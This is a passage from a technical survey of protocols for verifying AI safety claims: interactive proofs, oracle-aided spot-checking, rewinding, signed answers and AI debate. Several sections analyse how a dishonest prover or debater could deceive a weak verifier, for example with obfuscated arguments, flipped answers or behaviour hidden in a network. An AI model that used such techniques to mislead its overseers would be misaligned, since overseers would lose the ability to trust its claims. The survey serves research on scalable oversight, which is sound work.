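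SecureCROWN keeps the customer's input secret as well as the weights. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) let the two parties run CROWN jointly on data split into random-looking shares. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection. But it assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so it doesn't protect against a developer who cheats, and no third party can check the result later.

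*Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, a thesis from Emory University, replaces bounds with a proof that the network behaved correctly on randomly chosen inputs. This takes much less computation, but it supports only a statistical claim.

### Has anyone proved a universal claim directly?

No published experiment appears to apply sumcheck, blic or icdp directly to the claim that a neural network has no violation. The only evidence for this is what researchers list as related work. The private certification systems that Zhong and colleagues discuss prove or carry out particular computations, and ResCertify's list from November includes no protocol for networks.

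Such a proof would be possible for very small input spaces. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. With 6 bits for each, there are $2^{30}$ possible inputs, and testing them all takes about $1.4\cdot10^{13}$ multiplications. Suppose proving a calculation takes 500 times as much work as doing it, as is roughly true for PANDA, and that each core performs a billion multiplications a second. A server with 100 cores would then need about 20 hours to produce a GKR proof that covers all of these inputs, not just one neighbourhood. This is a rough estimate, because the factor of 500 comes from a different calculation.

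There is little reason to do this when the weights are public, since a customer could run the same test on a single core in about four hours. Six bits also divide the distance between two aircraft, which ranges up to about 60,000 feet, into coarse steps of nearly 1,000 feet, and the proof would not cover the values in between. Each additional bit per input multiplies the prover's work by 32. The 6-bit digit classifier has 4,704 input bits, so testing all its inputs is impossible, and a direct proof would need a protocol that can follow a verifier's shortcuts.

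## Does the method still work when the judge is a person?

Many safety claims about language models have the form "no input makes the model produce an output that a person would call harmful". Nobody has a definition of "harmful" that a program could evaluate, so the specification relies on a person's judgement instead of a formula. Sumcheck cannot handle such a specification because its last step needs a value at a point where a person has nothing to judge.

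Suppose the small network from earlier outputs its two bits $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a reviewer decides which of the four possible outputs are harmful. Let $H(h_1,h_2)$ be 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that $H$ sums to 0 over all inputs. If the challenges are again 5 and 7, the network's part gives $h_1=35$ and $h_2=-30$ as before, so the verifier needs $H(35,-30)$.

Exactly one polynomial with no power above 1 agrees with the reviewer on all four outputs, so there is a correct value at this point. If the reviewer objects only to $(1,1)$, the polynomial is $h_1h_2$, and its value is $-1050$, or 61 modulo 101. If the reviewer also objects to $(0,1)$, it is $h_1h_2+(1-h_1)h_2=h_2$, and its value is $-30$, or 71. The verifier therefore has to know the reviewer's opinion of every possible output to find the value. That is easy for four outputs but infeasible for 1,000-bit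 outputs, of which there are about $10^{301}$. The value is a sum over the reviewer's answers, so the prover could state it and offer another sumcheck to prove it, but that sumcheck would end at another random point, where the verifier would need the same kind of value again.

### Theorems that survive a black box

Complexity theorists model the reviewer as an oracle, a black box that anyone can question but nobody can inspect. A theorem relativises if it stays true whenever every party has access to the same oracle, whichever oracle that is. Proofs that only simulate one program with another usually relativise. For example, the proof that interactive proofs cannot go beyond PSPACE uses a program that searches the tree of possible exchanges. If the verifier consults an oracle during an exchange, that program can consult it too. Proofs that use arithmetisation usually don't relativise, because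 arithmetisation needs a formula to translate and a black box doesn't provide one.

*Relativization*, by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, traces the interest in oracles to a 1975 paper in which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ. A proof that relativises therefore cannot settle whether P equals NP.

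Sipser and Fortnow (1988) proved the corresponding result for interactive proofs in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* by constructing an oracle relative to which some problem in coNP has no interactive proof. One such problem is deciding whether the oracle answers "no" to every $n$-bit question. Suppose it does, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this. If we change the answer to one randomly chosen question to "yes", the claim becomes false, but a dishonest prover can send exactly what the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can detect the change only by asking that one question. For $n=100$ and a verifier that asks a million questions, the probability of this is below $10^{-24}$, so the verifier accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. To build a single oracle that defeats every possible verifier, one can handle the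 verifiers one at a time, using a different question length for each.

Almost any oracle has the same effect as this one. In *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved that if a fair coin decides each of the oracle's answers, then with probability 1, relative to that oracle, some problem in coNP has no interactive proof and IP differs from PSPACE. Shamir showed that IP equals PSPACE without an oracle, so this result refuted the hypothesis, attributed to Charles Bennett and John Gill, that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one.

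### Must a result relativise to matter for AI safety?

In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute proposed, as a heuristic, that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team argues that the verifiers will be people, and that people resemble oracles because one can ask them questions but cannot write them down as a circuit or evaluate them at points of a finite field. Sumcheck and IP = PSPACE fail this test, while debate, in which two opposed provers argue before a weak judge, passes it.

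The team limits the heuristic in several ways. It has not defined exactly what a non-relativising result is, and it would welcome a counterexample to the heuristic, since techniques that do not relativise are often more powerful. The heuristic applies only when the checker is something like a person. If a stronger verifier is available, such as a program that can check the answer, other techniques may work. A result that relativises may also not be useful. A single oracle that everyone can question represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of a machine's intuition.

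A neural network with known weights is a circuit, not a black box, so the verifier in the example above could evaluate it at $(5,7)$. The only black box was the person in the specification. The specifications for ACAS Xu and for local robustness are formulas, so the oracle results don't rule out proving that a network meets them. People choose these specifications, but they do so before the protocol begins.

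The network itself becomes a black box if its developer keeps the weights secret, unless the developer commits to them cryptographically, as in PANDA.

### A classifier in the person's place

Sumcheck works again if a trained classifier replaces the person, as described earlier. To conclude that the network never produces a harmful output, however, one needs two universal claims:

- The classifier flags none of the network's outputs.
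- The classifier flags every output that a person would call harmful.

The prover can establish only that the classifier never flags the network, because the claim that the classifier misses nothing still contains the person.

Testing the classifier cannot fill this gap. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens, and a classifier that misjudges one in a billion of them misjudges $10^{91}$. The network's outputs are also not a random sample of these texts. If developers train the network until the classifier stops flagging its outputs, the network may have learned to write harmful texts that the classifier misses. A stricter classifier misses fewer harmful texts but flags more harmless ones, so the claim that it never flags the network's outputs is more likely to be false.

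Replacing the human judge with a fixed classifier can still be useful. Reviewers can study one classifier for years and use it for many networks. A proof then rules out every failure the classifier detects, including failures on inputs nobody thought to test.

The alternative is to keep the human judge and settle for a weaker claim. If reviewers find nothing harmful in the network's answers to 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, they can be 95% confident that it gives harmful answers to fewer than about 0.1% of prompts from the same source. This needs no prover, but it doesn't rule out rare failures.

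### When a single answer decides the result

In *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi accept that results for AI safety should relativise, but they look for protocols with a single prover because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

One approach studies a circuit in which some gates query an oracle, such as an expert or a database. For example, a model might draft a long legal contract in which only an expert can judge each passage. The prover must run in polynomial time, and the verifier must query the oracle far fewer times than the circuit does. This goal is more modest than proving a universal claim, because a polynomial-time prover could carry out the whole computation, whereas a claim such as "no output is harmful" may cover exponentially many outputs.

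Even this is impossible in general. Consider a computation that asks an expert a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is even. Changing any one answer changes the result. A dishonest prover can flip one randomly chosen answer and otherwise run the honest prover's program. If the verifier asks the expert 1,000 of the questions, it has only a 0.1% chance of including the one whose answer was flipped.

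*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a version of this idea for random oracles. For every time limit $t$, some $t$-step computation has no protocol in which the verifier's number of oracle questions grows more slowly than $t$. This holds even if the protocol has more rounds, or if it only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power. Without an oracle, limiting the prover's computing power makes very short arguments possible, as in Kilian's construction. The theorem does not rule out a verifier that repeats the whole computation itself, which requires no prover.

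Barbara and colleagues also consider claims that some hidden input makes a computation accept. In the worst case, the prover's messages for such a claim cannot be much shorter than the hidden input, even if the verifier can ask the oracle polynomially many questions.

### Spot-checking a tolerant computation

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation. They call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a million reviewers vote on a question and 60% say yes. Switching 100,000 votes from yes to no would produce a tie, so the majority remains if fewer than 10% of the votes change.

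A dishonest prover that claims the opposite result must therefore lie about at least 10% of the votes. The verifier can pick 20 votes at random and ask those reviewers directly. The probability that it misses every lie is at most $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With 100 votes it is below 0.003%, and neither figure depends on how many reviewers there are. If the prover must lie about at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes, a verifier that checks $2/\varepsilon$ of them misses every lie with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}$, which is less than $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

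The prover must fix all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so the simplest of the protocols uses a hash tree, as in Kilian's construction:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. The prover uses Kilian's argument to show that it has a list with this root, and that with these answers the computation asks exactly these questions and gives the claimed result.
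3. The verifier picks $2/\varepsilon$ positions at random, and the prover opens the list there.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

The oracle can be a person, because it has to answer only real questions. Polynomials appear only in the second step, if at all, and by then the oracle's answers are ordinary data in a list. The protocol takes a constant number of rounds. By the theorem, it accepts a false claim with probability at most one half, and the parties can reduce this probability by repeating the protocol.

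### How many real tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when people give the answers. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a single answer would not mean much. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer helps less than one might expect. Suppose a result depends on each of 1,000 questions, and nine people answer each one. Five wrong answers to the same question are enough to change the result, so the computation tolerates only four wrong answers in 9,000. Spot-checking at this $\varepsilon$ takes 4,500 questions, while a verifier working without redundancy or a prover would need only 1,000. Chen and colleagues list a theory of redundancy as an open problem.

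Their contract is not robust either if every passage has to be correct, because one wrong verdict changes the result. The claim that a network has no harmful output is also not robust, since a single violation makes it false. Overall judgements, such as whether most experts would approve a report, are more likely to be robust.

The model also idealises the person. In the model, the honest prover gets every answer from the oracle. If the oracle is an expert, this takes as much of the expert's time as doing the task without a protocol, so in practice an AI system would have to predict most of the answers. The published protocol rejects after a single mismatch, so if 1% of the predictions are wrong, an honest prover passes 20 spot-checks only 82% of the time and 100 spot-checks only 37%. A verifier that tolerated a few mismatches would avoid most of these rejections, but would need more spot-checks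 to reach the same soundness. People can also give different answers to the same question on different days, while an oracle in these theorems is a fixed function.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The hash tree protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against every prover. These use a proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier only has to reject lists that are far from every acceptable list, meaning that they differ from each one in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the entries.

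Suppose first that the computation can write down all its questions before it receives any answers. The input and the oracle then determine the true list of questions and answers. If the claimed result is false, robustness guarantees that the true list is far from every list that would give that result. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover and the verifier carry out a proof of proximity that the list leads to the claimed result. At the end, the verifier needs the entries at a few positions.
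2. The prover sends these entries, and the verifier checks each answer with the oracle.
3. The prover uses the GKR protocol to show that the computation really asks these questions at these positions.

Without the GKR proof, the prover could cheat by giving a true answer to a different question. If the verifier asked for the expert's verdict on passage 17 of a contract, for example, the prover could send passage 18 with the expert's genuine verdict on it.

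Many tasks are adaptive, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might first ask an expert which of two readings of a clause a court would adopt, then whether that reading is lawful. GKR can't show that the second question is the right one, because that question depends on the expert's first answer, and GKR doesn't cover circuits with oracle gates.

Running another proof of proximity for the later questions, with the list of earlier answers as its input, may not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that the later questions follow from some list close to the true one. Even if the final result is robust, a few changed answers could lead to entirely different later questions. The prover could then wait to see which positions the verifier requests and choose whichever nearby list suits it best.

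To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum for each level of questions at the start. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, and no two lists close to the true one have the same checksum. At most one nearby list therefore fits, and the prover can no longer switch. For two levels, the full protocol works backwards:

1. The prover sends checksums for the answers at both levels.
2. A proof of proximity shows that both lists together lead to the claimed result and match the checksums. The verifier requests a few entries from each list and checks the answers with the oracle.
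3. Another proof of proximity shows that the requested questions from the later level follow from the earlier answers, and that the earlier answers match their checksum. The verifier requests a few more of the earlier entries and checks these answers too.
4. GKR shows that all the requested questions from the earlier level are correct. This involves no oracle, because these questions depend only on the input.

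With more levels, the parties repeat the third step for each one. The checksums need no cryptographic assumption, but they are long. For a circuit of depth $D$ with $\ell$ oracle gates, the verifier's time has one term that grows with $\varepsilon\ell D$ and another that grows with $1/\varepsilon$. A computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the parties may choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ to balance the two terms. With a million oracle gates, $\varepsilon=0.001$ makes both $\varepsilon\ell$ and $1/\varepsilon$ equal to 1,000. The verifier then asks more questions than at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but does less other work. The protocol with the hash tree avoids this trade-off, because its verifier's time doesn't grow with $\varepsilon\ell D$.

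### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues have another protocol for computations that are not robust. It assumes instead that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and it needs only one oracle question. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$ that encodes the questions and a polynomial $F$ that encodes the answers. It then uses Kilian's argument to show that the computation gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier draws a random point $u$, the prover opens both commitments at $u$, and the verifier asks the oracle whether $F(u)=O(G(u))$.

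Suppose, for example, that the oracle squares numbers modulo 101 and the computation asks for the squares of 3 and 5. The polynomial $G(z)=2z+1$ gives these questions at $z=1$ and $z=2$, and the honest answers lie on

$$F(z)=(2z+1)^2=4z^2+4z+1.$$

To claim that the second answer is 26 instead of 25, a dishonest prover could commit to $4z^2+5z$, which gives 9 and 26. If the verifier draws $u=10$, the prover has to open this polynomial as 450, which is 46 modulo 101. The oracle's answer to the question $G(10)=21$ is 441, which is 37 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. Any false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than 2 of the 101 points.

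A dishonest prover cannot change just one answer. Barbara and colleagues point out that low-degree oracles differ from random ones in this respect, because any two different low-degree polynomials disagree at many points. Their impossibility proof for random oracles therefore does not carry over to low-degree ones.

However, the computation never queried the square of 21. The verifier asks only one question, at a random field point, and the protocol assumes that the oracle can answer it, which a person cannot do. The problem from the start of this section therefore remains. The protocol suits databases better, because every database extends to a low-degree polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts has to compute the value of that extension, which generally means going through every entry.

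The table compares the four protocols. Here $d$ is the number of levels of questions, $D$ is the circuit depth, $n$ is the input length, and $2^{-\sigma}$ is the error for protocols that are sound against every prover. Queries and rounds are orders of magnitude without logarithmic factors, except in the last row.

| Computation or oracle | Sound against | Verifier's oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
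| Robust, all questions known in advance | every prover | $\sigma/\varepsilon$ | $D$ |
| Robust, adaptive | every prover | $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ | $dD$ |
| Robust, adaptive, with a hash tree | provers with limited computing power | $1/\varepsilon$ | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | $\log n$ |

### Rewinding the prover

If the prover is an AI model on the verifier's own computer, the verifier can save the prover's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of commitments. The prover computes its list of answers but does not send it. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for one entry, then restores the state and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the earlier request, so it cannot adapt its answers, and the effect is the same as if it had written down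 the whole list.

The resulting protocol for robust computations is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ oracle questions, however many levels of questions there are. The verifier must first read the circuit, but it can reuse this work for every later input. Soundness fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not reset. For a model suspected of deception, the verifier would therefore have to cut off every file, network connection and other program that could carry a message from one run to the next.

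Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that takes only six bright pixels of an image and outputs whether they fit a given digit. The computation queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took the majority vote. As the computation grew from 256 queries to about 67 million, the verifier's median stayed between 74 and 80 queries, with an error of $2^{-40}$. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long.

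The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but the task did not really need a prover. If 80% of the votes agree, a poll of about 150 random votes finds the majority as reliably as the protocol does. A prover helps more when combining the answers, or working out what to ask, takes a lot of computation. The experiment also does not show how the protocol would perform with people, since the oracle was a program that always gives the same answer to the same question.

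### Signed answers

Robustness becomes unnecessary if the person signs every answer. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the oracle digitally signs each question together with its answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a succinct argument that the computation used only these and produced the claimed result. A prover that changes even one answer would have to forge a signature, so the method also works for the computation that checks whether the number of "yes" answers is even. The verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret.

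Signatures also let the prover keep data confidential. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, some computations with a random oracle have no protocol that hides the prover's data. They give the example of a drug company that wants to prove what a secret molecule does. A partner would have to know what the molecule is to ask a laboratory to test it, but a signed test result can convince the partner without revealing it.

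Signed answers also let a file replace the conversation. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, construct short files that anyone can check without asking the oracle anything, and that the prover can update as a computation continues. Without signatures, they can do this only for robust computations, and the checker needs a secret key to hide which answers it will examine. If a fixed public procedure chose those answers, a prover could work out the choice in advance and lie about the rest. They prove that no deterministic public checker can handle all robust computations, or even a simple majority vote, if it asks the oracle relatively few questions and the public set-up data is much shorter than the input.

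Signing saves the verifier's time but not the signer's, because the prover needs a signed answer to every question that comes up in the computation. For a contract with 1,000 passages, an expert would have to judge each passage once, and then any number of customers could check the result. For a claim that none of a network's possible outputs is harmful, a reviewer would have to judge and sign every possible output.

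## What changes when a second model argues the other side?

In a debate, one model, the proponent, defends a claim, and another, the opponent, attacks it. A weaker judge decides which of them wins. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly.

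A debate about a universal claim needs only one move. The proponent claims that a network has no violation, the opponent names an input, and the judge runs the network on it. The opponent wins if the input is allowed and the output breaks the specification, and otherwise the proponent wins.

If the claim is that the earlier network with units $h_1$ and $h_2$ satisfies the specification $h_1+h_2\le0$, the opponent names the input $(1,0)$. The judge computes $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$, which refutes the claim. All four inputs satisfy the looser specification $h_1+h_2\le1$, so the opponent loses whichever one it names.

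An opponent, however capable, can win only if the claim is false, and it is certain to win if it has found a violation. The judge needs no random numbers, polynomials or finite field. It can be a person, who only has to say whether one real output is harmful.

The judge can therefore check a claim even when it involves a black box. If an oracle answers "no" to every 100-bit question except one, the opponent names that question and the judge asks the oracle only that.

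But the record of such a debate shows only that the opponent named an input and the network handled it correctly, so it is not a certificate. It is evidence of safety only if the opponent could have found a violation if one existed, and would have named it.

### Why longer debates reach PSPACE

With more moves, the debaters can settle claims that mix "for every" and "there is". If the claim is that a controller has a safe action in every state, the opponent names a state, the proponent names an action, and the judge checks whether that action is safe there. Irving and colleagues show that debates with polynomially many moves and a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Debates of this form can't decide problems outside PSPACE, which is also the limit for interactive proofs with one prover.

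Counting shows how a debate handles exponentially many cases. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below $2^n$, and the same method counts violations. Suppose the proponent claims that the small network violates $h_1+h_2\le0$ on exactly one input, although it does so on both $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The proponent must give a count for each half of the input space, and it claims zero violations for $x_1=0$ and one for $x_1=1$. The opponent challenges the second count, and the proponent then claims that $(1,0)$ is a violation and $(1,1)$ is not. The opponent challenges the claim about $(1,1)$, the judge runs the network on that input and finds $h_1=1$, and the proponent loses.

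Sumcheck splits the total in the same way. In its first round, $p_1(0)$ and $p_1(1)$ are the claimed totals for the two halves. A verifier with a single prover can't tell which half contains the lie, so it continues at a random field point, where a lie about either half will probably show. In a debate, the opponent points to the half with the lie. The debate therefore uses only real inputs, and nobody needs the specification's value at a point such as $(5,7)$.

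The same halving works for any computation whose memory is small enough to write down. The proponent states what the memory contains halfway through, and the opponent says which half of the computation contains an error. Repeating this on the chosen half for 100 rounds reduces a computation of $2^{100}$ steps to a single step, which the judge checks. This step may be a question to a person or some other oracle, so the result relativises, unlike IP = PSPACE. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding a second, opposed prover restores relativisation.

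Debate becomes even more powerful if the judge can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with one another. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports that this form of debate covers all of NEXP. Because the debaters can swap sides, it also covers the claim that a controller is safe over $T$ steps, when the claim's length grows with the number of digits in $T$ rather than with $T$ itself. A single prover probably cannot establish such a claim.

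### What the judge has to take on trust

The table compares a debate with a single-prover proof such as sumcheck or Shamir's protocol.

| | Single-prover proof | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be strong? | the prover, or true claims go unproved | the debater on the correct side, or the judge may accept a false claim |
| Who must be honest? | nobody | the debater on the correct side |
| What does the judge do? | draws random challenges, compares polynomials and evaluates the specification at a field point | follows the moves and checks one real case |
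| Can the specification be a black box? | no, except in special cases such as robust computations | yes |

In a single-prover proof, a weak prover wastes the verifier's time but can't get an unsafe network accepted, whereas a weak opponent in a debate can allow that to happen. As Guan and colleagues put it, debate assumes that one of the powerful models is on the verifier's side, but oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted.

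The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. They suggest using the same weights for both debaters so that they are equally strong, but two copies of one model probably also overlook the same things. Irving and colleagues also describe a cycle that could disrupt training. Both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so the first one to start lying again wins.

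### When the opponent finds nothing

In a one-move debate, the opponent may name no violation even though one exists. The 6-bit digit classifier has about $10^{1416}$ possible inputs. If exactly one is a violation, an opponent that tests $10^{15}$ random inputs finds it with probability $10^{-1401}$, so its failure to name a violation is almost no evidence that none exists.

An opponent that studies the weights would often do far better than one that guesses. But finding violations is NP-complete, so probably no polynomial-time opponent succeeds on every unsafe network. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can hide behaviour in some networks so well that no feasible search will find it.

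With an opponent of realistic power, the one-move debate is what engineers call red-teaming, a determined search for failures. But the complexity theorem assumes an opponent that finds every violation. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to handle everything in PSPACE.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Longer debates were supposed to help a limited opponent by letting it follow the proponent's argument down to its flaw. Barnes and Christiano tested this by having people debate physics questions before human judges. They found that dishonest debaters could often build "obfuscated arguments", which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for someone who knows that the conclusion is false.

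*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from number theory. Let $N$ be the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and suppose neither debater can factor it. The proponent claims that $N$ is prime, divides the range from 2 to $\sqrt N$ into ten intervals, and claims that none of them contains a factor.

The opponent can run a quick test to show that $N$ is not prime, so one of the ten claims must be false. To identify which one, it would need to find roughly where the smaller factor lies. It can only guess, and the proponent then divides the chosen interval into ten again. After about 300 rounds, the debate reaches a single number, and the chance that this number is the factor is about $10^{-300}$.

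The proponent makes a universal claim. For example, a network might take a number from this range and raise an alarm if the number divides $N$, while its specification forbids alarms. The opponent can be certain that some input violates the specification without being able to identify that input.

In this example the opponent can also win by showing the judge the primality test. Barnes and Christiano doubt that factoring would cause trouble in a real debate. They worry more about subjects in which honest arguments are also long and fragile. Two honest arguments about physics each contained about 30 statements when the debaters had expanded less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement about any final statement was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a statement to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider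 unreasonable to expect.

A dishonest debater can produce such an argument without expertise in cryptography. It picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It supports this sub-claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to derive any conclusion from them.

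Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a randomised checker can verify the answer from a fixed document. MA is probably no larger than NP. With such debaters, the judge again cannot verify a universal claim that has no short certificate.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to forbid the proponent from leaving anything out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a protocol for a computation that may consult human judgement along the way:

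1. The proponent writes down every step of the computation, including the answer it expects a person to give to each question.
2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and asks a person if the step depends on human judgement.

An honest opponent repeats the computation and looks for the first step where its result differs from the proponent's. For a computation of $T$ steps, the honest debater's work is proportional to $T\log T$, while the number of human judgements doesn't depend on $T$. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. This protocol also works for computations that are not robust, such as reporting whether the number of "yes" answers is even. If the proponent flips one answer, the opponent points to it and the judge asks one question.

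The drawback of debate is that someone has to write out the whole argument. If the argument for a network's safety is a list of test results, it has one entry for every possible input. Both debaters could write out this list for a network with 30 input bits, but not for the digit classifier, which has 4,704. If the network has a short certificate, the debaters can argue about that instead, but an ordinary program could check it too, so the debate is useful mainly where some steps need human judgement.

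The protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers accurately. Because people disagree, the paper has a second version in which each answer is random and the proponent states the probability of a "yes". This version requires a computation whose result depends only mildly on those probabilities. If each probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final result must shift by at most $K\delta$. $K$ is small for an average over many people's answers and large for a computation that checks whether the number of "yes" answers is even or odd.

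The number of human answers grows with $K^2$, not with the length of the computation. But even for $K=1$, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in a stated probability, which takes about 20 million answers with the constants in the published protocol.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits. In its protocol for a circuit, the proponent writes down the value of every gate and the opponent names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, and checks whether the gate would produce that output from those inputs. For a circuit with $s$ gates, the judge reads at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, rounded up.

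Suppose the opponent has named an input to the digit classifier, whose circuit has about 5 million gates. The proponent writes out a run on that input that ends in "no violation", and the opponent points to a gate where the run goes wrong. The judge reads 26 bits, 23 for the gate's number and 3 for its values, and doesn't have to read the input, which alone is 4,704 bits long.

The paper proves that this is typical. For every problem that debate can decide, the judge needs to read only on the order of $\log n$ bits when the input has length $n$. Hardly any problem needs less. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must be able to reach each of them. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ positions, so $\ell$ must be more than $\log_2 n$.

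However, these theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They reduce how much the judge has to read, but they don't make the opponent's search easier. Once the opponent has found a violation, the judge can confirm it by reading 26 bits. If the opponent misses a violation, the judge can't make up for that by reading more.

### Estimating instead of pointing

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, deals with obfuscated arguments by asking less of the opponent. The opponent no longer has to say where the flaw is. It only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true:

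1. The proponent divides its claim into $q$ sub-claims.
2. The opponent estimates the probabilities of their possible answers.
3. The proponent picks a sub-claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.
4. In the last round, the judge compares the opponent's estimate with human judgement.

The proponent also earns or loses points along the way, depending on whether it correctly predicts how the opponent's estimates will change between rounds.

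In the factoring example, the opponent can claim that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. Each claim of "no factor here" then has a probability of 90%. The proponent can pick an interval and argue that 90% is too low. It will usually be right, but the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the proponent hides the factor among ten intervals again, the next estimates are off by only about one point. The proponent could earn much more by showing that an estimate is badly wrong, but it would have to locate the factor first.

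Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a proponent who tells the truth can win if it can answer its own sub-claims and its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the proponent's case even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring toward safety, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

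The proof has three limits that matter for claims about networks. It bounds how often the proponent is wrong over a distribution of questions, so it gives no guarantee for the one network that a regulator cares about. The opponent's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also uses the correct answers to build the opponent's strategy. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

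### How many lies does it take to change the conclusion?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every question. The protocol relies on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few wrong answers can change a conclusion.

Their example is a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and the proponent says that 400 of them do. If there is no majority, at most 300 papers support the claim, so at least 100 of the 400 answers are false. An opponent that picks one of the 400 at random finds a false answer with probability at least one quarter, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 4.

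Now suppose the proponent says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. If even one of those 50 answers is false, the majority is lost, so the sensitivity is 50. The opponent might have to check all 50.

The general definition gives every sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge0$. A set $B$ of sub-claims is sensitive if reversing all the answers in $B$ changes the conclusion. Every sensitive set must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

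$$\rho=\min\Bigl\{\sum_i t_i\;:\;\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every sensitive set } B\Bigr\}.$$

If 400 of 600 papers are supporting, giving each of the 400 a weight of $1/100$ meets the condition, and the weights add up to 4. If 50 of 99 are supporting, each of the 50 is a sensitive set by itself and needs a weight of 1.

In each round, the proponent divides its claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. The opponent calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, the proponent loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the proponent's conclusion is false, its false answers form a sensitive set, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. After $d$ rounds a person judges the remaining statement, and a proponent that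 began with a false claim loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

With 600 sub-claims per round and three rounds, there are 216 million final statements. But if the sensitivity is 4, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least $1/64$, so about 190 debates reduce the proponent's chance of escaping detection to 5%.

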